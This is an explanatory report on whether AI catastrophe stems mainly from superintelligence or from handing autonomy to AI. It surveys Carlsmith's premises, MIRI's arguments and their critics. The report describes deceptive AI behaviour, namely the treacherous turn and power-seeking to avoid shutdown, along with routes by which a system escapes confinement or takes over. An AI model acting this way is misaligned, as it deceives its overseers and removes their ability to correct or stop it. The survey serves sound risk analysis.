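# Is the main route to AI catastrophe superintelligence, or handing autonomy to AI systems?

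## What capability, autonomy and catastrophe mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on computers with little human help. People have worried that machines might escape human control since the field began. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control".

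People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about what would cause it. Some think AI becomes catastrophic when it grows far more capable than humans. Others think the danger comes from letting AI systems act without effective human supervision, however capable the systems are, and they point to aircraft autopilots as proof that capable machines can stay under human authority. In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, the philosopher Wheeler draws a similar distinction between a superintelligence whose self-generated goals diverge from humanity's and the self-driving cars and weapons to which people are already ceding control. Others argue that capability itself leads people to cede control, because they stop checking machines that outperform them. Still others think the people who use AI are a greater threat than the AI.

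A good part of this dispute turns on words that different writers use differently, so the words come first.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what an AI system can do. Researchers measure it by the difficulty and range of the tasks the system completes. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability comes largely from the trained model, whereas autonomy depends on the deployment. A company can require a person to approve each of a model's actions, or let the same model run unattended all night. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "autonomy" this way in its glossary, where a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own and one with low autonomy often pauses for approval.

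Not everybody follows this usage. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorts tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. This is a useful measure, but it measures capability. Adopting it partly settles the dispute by definition, because a better model then counts as "more autonomous" even if nobody has granted it any new permissions.

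Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense. Wheeler, building on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, asks how far experience has shaped a system's inner mechanisms, how far those mechanisms are self-generated, and whether the system can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler argues that a nightmare superintelligence would also need its own life-plan. This report uses a weaker sense, in which an unattended script can be autonomous.

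Delegated authority is a separate concept, covering the decisions people have allowed a system to make and the money, tools and access they have allowed it to use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this formal authority can differ from practical influence. A system may have technical access that nobody meant to authorise, or it may sway the person who makes the decision. "Handover" means people and institutions passing decisions to AI systems, in one step or in many. "Supervision" means people monitoring a system with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it, so a manager who clicks "approve" without understanding the request is not supervising in this sense.

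Critch and Krueger organise their report around delegation, which means people handing responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They classify it first by the number of people and then by the number of systems. Single/single delegation is one person (or one united institution) relying on one system, and multi/multi delegation is many people relying on many systems. The field's usual term, "alignment", fits the single/single case well enough but fits badly once the people involved want different things. Critch and Krueger expect the single/single case not to last, because as soon as one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control and competitors will copy the system. As a warning, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which rival firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce a collapse that none of the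 firms wanted.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions include some autonomy, so evidence that "agents" misbehave is evidence about capability and autonomy combined.

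### Four cases

The mixture comes apart if one looks at systems that are high on one dimension and low on the other.

| Case | Capability | Autonomy | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | High | One boiler |
| Automatic launch-on-warning system | Low | High | Nuclear weapons |
| Mathematics model whose output people check | Very high | Low | Almost none |
| Capable agent with open internet access | Very high | High | Broad, and hard to bound |

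A thermostat acts thousands of times a year without anyone's approval, and nobody fears it. In discussing learning, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a thermostat responds to the temperature even though its control rule may never change.

Launch-on-warning is the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. If no person stood between the sensor and the missile, a false reading could kill millions of people, even if the software were as simple as a burglar alarm's. This system would be more dangerous than the thermostat, which is just as unsupervised, because somebody gave it control of nuclear weapons. So even the best case for the view that unsupervised machines are dangerous at any level of intelligence depends on how much authority people delegate to them.

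The mathematics model, by contrast, may surpass every living mathematician, but people check each proof before relying on it, so a wrong one wastes only an afternoon. This safeguard depends partly on the subject. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, but that may not be true of a business strategy or a new drug design. A model with no tools can also affect the world through the people who believe it.

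The agent with open internet access can write to strangers, run code and perhaps spend money. Nearly everyone in the dispute is nervous about it, so it is a poor test. If it does something terrible, either its capability or its autonomy could be the cause, and one would need the other three cases, or something like them, to tell which mattered.

Real products also show that autonomy and capability can be separate. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) scores AI products and types of deployment for the autonomy they make available, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to code eight features of each. Robotic process automation, office software that repeats clerical steps by fixed rules, scores 0.873, higher than governed AI agents inside large companies (0.819) and template-based medical assistants (0.338). These scores depend on the study's choice of features.

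### Measuring autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and also mentions the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), which grades autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they keep the agent's model and tools the same and ask it at each level for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

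| Level | The user's role | What happens with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and split the tasks; the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences; the user can pause it or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
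| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy.

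The scale has two weaknesses, the first of which Feng and colleagues acknowledge. A level 5 agent that earns money alone is about as risky as a level 4 agent that fails without help but needs only one click of approval, even though the level 5 agent looks more dangerous. The second is that their proposed test partly measures capability. It runs an agent without help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent succeeds, and sets the autonomy level by the least involvement needed. A more capable agent needs less help, so it gets a higher autonomy level.

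It may be impossible to keep capability and autonomy entirely apart, because they can rise together in practice even though they are logically separate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer. The definitions here leave open whether better models cause people to give up some control, which a later section addresses.

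### Superintelligence, AGI and prepotent AI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition Critch and Krueger quote. This definition doesn't require autonomy, so a superintelligence could in principle be kept isolated and only answer questions.

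Other definitions exclude the sealed-room case. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that urges governments to block the most dangerous systems, expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence". It defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have some of these properties without the others, such as a Go program that is brilliant but narrow or a chatbot that is general but takes no actions. When the essay appeared in March 2025, Aguirre considered the combination unique to humans. Aguirre uses "full" AGI for a system that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, and superintelligence for one that exceeds the combined expertise of humanity.

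Both sides of the dispute can cite Aguirre's essay. Aguirre warns about superintelligence in the strongest terms, which seems to support the capability view. But the superintelligence in that warning includes autonomy, and the "Tool AI" Aguirre would build instead may be very capable as long as it lacks the full combination.

Critch and Krueger start their argument from "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. Deploying a prepotent system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try. Critch and Krueger grant that a superintelligence could probably threaten human survival, but they think a system could do so with far fewer abilities.

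They name several abilities that might suffice. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the world's scientists and engineers at independent research and construction. Another is fast replication. A virus can destroy an animal without being more intelligent in any ordinary sense, because it only has to beat the immune system. The third is social acumen, the skill to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. A technology may also become prepotent after its release.

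Humans, unlike machines, can survive only within a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food conditions. Most large changes to the planet would push at least one of these conditions outside that range, so an unstoppable change caused by prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless someone had taken care to make it safe. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned prepotent AI" only for systems that humanity could not survive.

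Prepotence is a useful concept here because it describes a system's effect on the world without assuming either route to catastrophe. A system might become prepotent through great intelligence, speed or control that people surrender. The concept's weakness is that a test score can't establish prepotence, because being sure that a system is unstoppable would require trying to stop it.

### Misalignment and the three endpoints

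Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In misuse, the system does what a person asks, and the person intends harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate the two because the remedies differ. They also add systemic risks, which emerge from AI's place in larger social systems and which no single actor intends. They admit that many real cases fall into more than one category.

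They also distinguish catastrophic from existential harm. A catastrophe in their sense affects something like a tenth of the world's population, but humanity can recover from it. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, which Sienicki and Sienicki divide into three endpoints.

Human extinction means that no humans remain alive, so the death of billions would not count if anyone survived. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but are permanently unable to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that ends after centuries does not qualify. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any real influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic means of regaining it, though they could remain numerous, healthy and rich. This could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of decisive resources against human wishes, or gradually, through many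 separate acts of delegation.

Requiring that a catastrophe be permanent makes every side's case hard to establish. Someone who explains how an AI system could black out a continent still has to explain why humanity would never recover.

### The conditions of the autonomous route

How might a system reach such an endpoint by its own actions? Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, set out what an analyst should examine:

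- capability, in the tasks that matter for the particular harm;
- autonomy, in choosing and executing steps with little human intervention;
- access to tools, networks, institutions or people through which its output has effects;
- persistence, so that its activity continues and its effects build up;
- strategic competence, the ability to anticipate opponents and adapt to them;
- weak safeguards, from testing before release to intervention afterwards.

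A further ingredient is the misalignment itself, without which an able, free and poorly guarded system might simply do its job.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give each item a score between 0 and 1 and multiply the scores, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. That would treat every factor as necessary for risk, and most are not. A text-only model with no tools would score 0 on direct access, so the formula would return no risk however high the other scores were, even though people read the text and may act on it. Persistence isn't necessary either, because one brief action can do lasting damage after the system has stopped running. Nor is strategy, since an error can have enormous consequences without it.

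The list of factors also depends on the route. For misuse, they keep capability, access and weak safeguards, replace misalignment with the severity of the human's harmful purpose, and leave autonomy out of the short list. They write the autonomous route only as an unspecified function of its factors, with no weights. They also sketch a smooth curve with terms for how pairs of factors interact, but say that nobody has calibrated it.

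Their accounting of probability is more definite. Call the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe p, and call Q the chance that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids all three endpoints. The existential risk is then

p × (1 − Q) + the chance of reaching an endpoint with no such catastrophe.

The last term, which is easy to forget, covers a slow and comfortable loss of control. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the probability of such a loss is zero.

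Sienicki and Sienicki take a position between the two sides. They argue that a system can become highly consequential without beating humans at everything, because specialised skill, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can be enough for serious harm. They add that this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Their framework can be used to find gaps in an argument but not to rank the routes, because it contains no measured probabilities.

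### Five meanings of "main route"

Ranking the two routes requires knowing what "main" means, and people use the word in at least five ways. It can mean the necessary condition for catastrophe, the most likely path, the earliest path, or the path with the worst outcome. It can also mean the factor that is easiest to change, which a government with limited time might care about most.

A made-up forecaster will show how far apart the answers can lie. Suppose that she believes the following about this century (the numbers are inventions and carry no evidence):

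| Path | Chance | Could happen from | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic launch system fires on a false alarm | 0.5% | Now | Irreversible collapse |
| A superintelligence escapes control | 3% | 2035 | Extinction |
| Institutions hand decisions to expert-level AI and cannot take them back | 5% | 2060 | Permanent disempowerment |

Her most likely path is the slow handover, and her earliest is the false alarm. If she thinks extinction is the worst outcome, her worst path is the escaped superintelligence, although someone who dreads permanent subjection more would choose a different one. The only condition all her paths share is that nobody with the power to stop the process does so in time, which is not very informative. The easiest factor to change may be which tools and accounts companies give their agents, since a company can withdraw those in a day.

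So two people may agree about every fact and still name different main dangers. One names superintelligence because only it could kill everyone, and the other names autonomy because permissions can be fixed this week.

The choice of endpoint can also change the answer. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on ARCHES, Critch prefers to reserve "existential risk" for extinction because people can agree more easily on what extinction is. Under that rule, two rows of the forecaster's table drop out. Superintelligence then becomes both necessary for catastrophe and the most likely route to it, though it was neither before and her forecasts have not changed.

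## The case that superintelligence is the main danger

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published an argument that people in this dispute still use. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first machine to surpass humans in this way would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

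Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about that proviso. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the bleakest answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AI capability will not stop at the human level, that systems more capable than humans will pursue goals, that those goals will be wrong, and that wrong goals combined with that much capability will be lethal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the same case at essay length.

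People who take the argument seriously differ widely in how confident they are in it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of such arguments, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to look for plausibility rather than proof.

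### Capability does not stop at the human level

The physical part of the argument is that machine intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level. MIRI notes that a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not expand this way, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which cannot widen much further without making it hard to walk.

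The historical evidence on how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability is mixed. MIRI points to Go, where AI went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, dates amateur-level chess programs to the 1950s and champion-level play to 1997, so machines took about four decades to get from one to the other.

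Grace is equally doubtful about Good's explosion. Technology already helps people improve technology, and nobody calls that an explosion, so a feedback loop can exist and still be slow. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance. No machine can beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, and machines may never forecast the weather much further ahead than people do now. Grace guesses, though, that the tasks that matter leave a lot of room.

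All of this bears on how quickly AI might pass the human level, but none of it shows that capability stops there. Speed matters a great deal, because if roughly human-level systems are around for years before superintelligent ones, people can study their failures and use them for safety work. The claim that capability will pass the human level, at whatever speed, is the most secure part of the case. An estimate above 90% is much easier to defend if that happens fast.

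### Capable systems pursue goals

AI companies are already trying to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. MIRI also expects them because it sees solving problems over a long time horizon as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. For example, a system that can get a factory built must notice when a permit is denied and find another way to proceed. Bales and colleagues point out that pursuing a goal in this way doesn't require consciousness or humanlike desires.

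Grace objects that "goal" is used for very different things. A utility maximiser ranks every possible outcome on one scale and takes the action it expects to score highest, so it has some use for almost every resource in the universe. No physical system can be one, because the computation is intractable. Real systems lie on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is much further. Grace imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes ("if in the hallway, move north") that tidies reliably and never looks for a new way to do it. Buyers might well prefer that robot, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways.

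Some theorists expect systems to correct their own inconsistencies and so to move towards maximising. Grace gives an example in which a correction fails to remove the inconsistency. A creature prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it sets the two equal. It now values bananas and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still go in a circle. Grace admits that corrections like this may be rarer than ones that help.

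Part of this objection is weaker than it was in August 2022, when it was reasonable to imagine that most demand would be for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. Companies now sell agents that work unattended for long stretches. An agent that finishes a coding job overnight does pursue a task, but that doesn't show that it would pursue the task at any cost, or that it aims at anything after the job ends. A system with no aims for the distant future has little reason to seize control of it.

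### The goals will be wrong

MIRI divides the problem of giving an AI system the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment is getting a chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that the old stories about careless wishes don't apply yet, because nobody can reliably give a system even a badly chosen goal.

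The reason is that developers adjust a huge network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in code, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected only for passing on genes but produced people who like sugar and fat. These were signs of nutritious food until people invented junk food.

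Researchers have seen small versions of this in the laboratory. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to pick up shields while gathering virtual apples among monsters, and kept doing so where there were no monsters.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not see that its goal is foolish. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept this if intelligence means the ability to find means to an end. But they think only a richer intelligence, one that also reflects on its ends, would threaten humanity, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection.

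A better objection is that the errors in an AI's goals may be too small to matter. Humans already differ in their values and mostly coexist. Yudkowsky once argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a person writing down values from memory might make this mistake, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Networks that learn faces from many examples hardly ever leave out the nose. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining error may be tolerable.

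Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that language models understand morality rather well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives every living person tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider this plan if curing cancer as quickly as possible were its sole aim, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

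That answers the worry that machines will take instructions too literally. It does much less to answer MIRI's worry that a system may understand human wishes perfectly and pursue something else. A good system would probably refuse politely in a chat window, but so would a bad one that was reasonably intelligent.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described a problem he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because developers who notice its real goal will retrain it or switch it off. Once the system is strong enough to overpower them, it can pursue the same goal openly, so the first clear sign of trouble may come when nobody can respond to it.

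If this is right, behavioural tests are much less useful. Suppose an aligned system and a patient misaligned system would each pass a safety test 99% of the time. A pass then gives no evidence about which kind of system was tested. MIRI compares such testing to trying to learn whether a candidate would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes such patience as a fairly specific behaviour. The system must have aims that extend beyond its training, stand to gain from release, and keep up the deception while people look for it. If capability grows slowly, systems that scheme badly should appear before systems that scheme well, which would give developers a warning and something to practise on.

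MIRI doubts that practice on weaker systems would be enough, because many of the problems don't appear at safe levels of capability and developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". The fact that there must be a first try doesn't show that developers will fail it. That depends on how closely the later failures resemble the earlier ones, and neither side can yet prove its answer. Anyone who fully accepts MIRI's argument also can't be reassured by a system's good behaviour, and needs other evidence, perhaps from inside the network.

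### Why wrong goals would be lethal

The claim that a system with a wrong goal would harm people, rather than just do something pointless, rests on instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2012. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and becoming more capable, help with nearly every final goal. Bales and colleagues observe that a system whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers, and could prove nothing while switched off. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces to help it win, without hating anybody.

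Thorstad points out that even if power is useful to many agents, it doesn't follow that many will pursue it. The catastrophe also requires that they pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They define an agent's power in a state *s* by how well it could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

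Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average. The discount rate γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions, meaning most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. They also prove that keeping options open tends to be the best policy, in the same sense of "most".

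As a simplified example, suppose an agent can settle in any one of six states, one of which is being switched off, and each state gets a different reward at random. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only one case out of six, so in the other five the best policy is to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. If Dreamland has a hundred states in the toy case and the rewards are shuffled among all the states, the highest reward lands in Dreamland 100 times out of 105, so most agents would go there. If real agents would do the same, designers have an easy fix. If real agents would instead recognise that entering Dreamland amounts to being switched off, then counting states is not a guide to what they do, because an agent follows the rewards it actually has,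 whatever the shuffled versions favour.

This seems right about the theorem, but the informal argument still holds in a conditional form. If a system's goal reaches far into the future and nothing in the goal protects people, then power is useful to the system and nothing holds it back. Whether AI systems will have such goals is the same question about wrong goals, so instrumental convergence adds less independent support than it first appears.

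Grace also points out that ruling the universe might help a person find romance, but it is so difficult and would take so many resources that nobody looking for romance considers it. The same obstacles should put off an AI system unless takeover is easy. The capability view has a good answer to this, because superintelligence would make takeover easy. A moderately capable system with the same bad goal would often do better by working for people and taking its share. This is perhaps the strongest reason for thinking that capability, rather than misalignment or autonomy alone, determines whether an AI system causes a catastrophe or is only a nuisance.

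### Intelligence does not convert freely into power

That answer assumes that great intelligence brings great power. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water while Bob orders drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of the knowledge other people have built up and the institutions through which they cooperate. Within a single society, too, intelligence brings less power than one might expect. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years.

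Comparisons between species don't settle the matter either. People often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, but Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice.

MIRI replies that readers should picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to run fewer. It thinks they would beat humanity as surely as a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

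The example of von Neumann has little force against a population like that, and Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. The objection works best against a single system somewhat smarter than a person. It also draws attention to the scientists' dependence on people, which the picture of the fast nation hides. The scientists run on chips that somebody owns and powers. People can refuse them bank accounts, legal rights and laboratories, and the money from their work may go to their owners. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the next section discusses, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a whole position on this gap between ability and power.

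Grace also tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual can. They cause real trouble but haven't ended the world. One answer, which Carlsmith gives, is that corporations are made of people, whose abilities limit them and whose values guide them. This is a fair answer, but it implies that superhuman ability and imperfect goals aren't enough for catastrophe. The absence of people inside the system must matter too, which brings the argument closer to the autonomy view.

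### Why autonomy may not be a separate variable

Supporters of the capability view argue that people can limit what a system does only until it is capable enough to change those limits. A superintelligence that can only send text to one engineer might persuade that engineer to connect it to the internet. If that failed, it might find a flaw in the software that confines it. On this view, sufficient capability soon leads to autonomy, so withholding autonomy works only on systems too weak to be the main danger.

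MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to conceal its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike. Even in Grace's sketch of a future where AI systems own nothing and most people distrust them, there is a constant risk that the systems will persuade people to hand over power. People may also give up control without being tricked, because the system is useful. Bales and colleagues mention that armies might give AI control of drones, and MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* covers this subject, which a later section takes up.

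The claim's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently capable". A sufficiently persuasive system could, almost by definition, persuade its guards, but nobody knows how persuasive it would have to be, or whether such persuasion is possible. Grace suggests that if advertisements became much better, people would soon become much better at resisting them. Software flaws support the claim better, since an attacker needs only one and doesn't have to persuade anyone.

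There may well be a level of capability above which an AI system can widen its own permissions, so that its autonomy follows from its capability. Below that level, the permissions people grant are a separate cause of danger and a separate means of control. Someone who thinks AI systems will soon pass that level therefore has reason to call superintelligence the main danger, while someone who thinks they will stay below it for decades has reason to worry more about permissions.

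### Carlsmith's argument without superintelligence

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. The argument concerns "APS" systems, which have three properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion;
- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
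- strategic awareness: their model is good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. An APS system doesn't have to beat humans at nearly everything, and a collection of smaller systems can qualify. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low threshold, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on a system that maximises utility.

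The case for superintelligence as the main danger depends on the system seeking power. Carlsmith reasons that a system that never seeks power can usually do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't resist when people step in. A melted-down nuclear reactor, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it. However, an automatic nuclear launch system could cause a catastrophe without seeking power, because its existing power is already enormous.

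Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises, all about the years up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their figures with the originals.

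| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | Capability |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | Deployment |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | Both |
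| High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Deployment |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Both |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Neither |

The last column involves some judgement. Alignment difficulty depends partly on the technology and partly on what tempts a company to release a product. Disempowerment depends on how capable the systems are and how much people have let them control. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is mainly an ethical question.

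The original calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The running product falls from 65% to 52%, then to 21%, 14% and 5.4%, before the final factor brings it to 5.1%. Multiplying is legitimate here, as it was not for Sienicki and Sienicki's scores, because each figure is a probability conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

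The estimate is unstable, ranging from about 1% to about 40% with Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises. The central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%. By November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's whole future, but that figure has no 2070 deadline. Anyone who thinks that APS systems are already here or certain to come can set the first factor to 1, which raises the original product to 7.9%.

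The superforecasters put the chance of all six premises at 1%. Multiplying their separate figures gives only 0.2%, which is a reason for caution about answers to questions of this sort. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which cover whether dangerous systems become possible and tempting, with a product of 42% against his 21%. They were much less worried about the last three, which cover what happens after release, with a product of 0.5% against 25%. The ethical question accounts for part of that gap, but without it Carlsmith's figure is still about twenty times theirs. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate therefore reflects doubt that people would let the failures grow, rather than doubt that capability was coming.

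Halving any factor in the table halves the answer. Cutting Possibility from 65% to 32.5% lowers the original 5.1% to 2.6%, and so does cutting High-impact failures from 65% to 32.5%, or Disempowerment from 40% to 20%. We therefore can't tell from the product alone whether capability or deployment is the "main" factor. The factors could still differ in how hard they are to halve, and in whether halving one changes the others. If a company keeps an APS system away from money and critical networks, High-impact failures and Disempowerment both become less likely while Possibility stays the same, unless the system is capable enough to get that access for itself.

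## The case that unsupervised autonomy is the main danger

An AI system has to act before it can harm anyone. To act, it needs access to something, such as a bank account, a computer network, a weapon or just a person who reads its output, and it needs permission to use that access. People grant both, so on this view the danger depends mainly on what they delegate to a system and how closely they supervise it.

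The argument draws much of its force from comparing the same model with and without human review. If a model drafts payments and an accountant checks each one before sending it, a mistake by the model wastes some of the accountant's time. If the model sends the payments itself, it could empty the account overnight. The model is the same in both cases, so the added danger must come from the added authority. But if a twenty-line script and an agent that could plan a fraud are given the same account, the agent is more dangerous because it is more capable. The argument therefore shows that delegation is necessary for harm, but not that it is the main cause. Proponents also claim that delegation is easier to control than capability, and that simple systems with enough authority can already do enormous damage.

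### Two papers against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly available AI models.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | Everything |
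| 2. Router | Chooses between paths through the program | How each function works |
| 3. Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | Which functions the program performs |
| 4. Multi-step agent | Decides which function to run next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

Up to level 4, developers control the code that the model can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A level 5 agent can write a function that its developers never thought of, including one that bypasses a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build such fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

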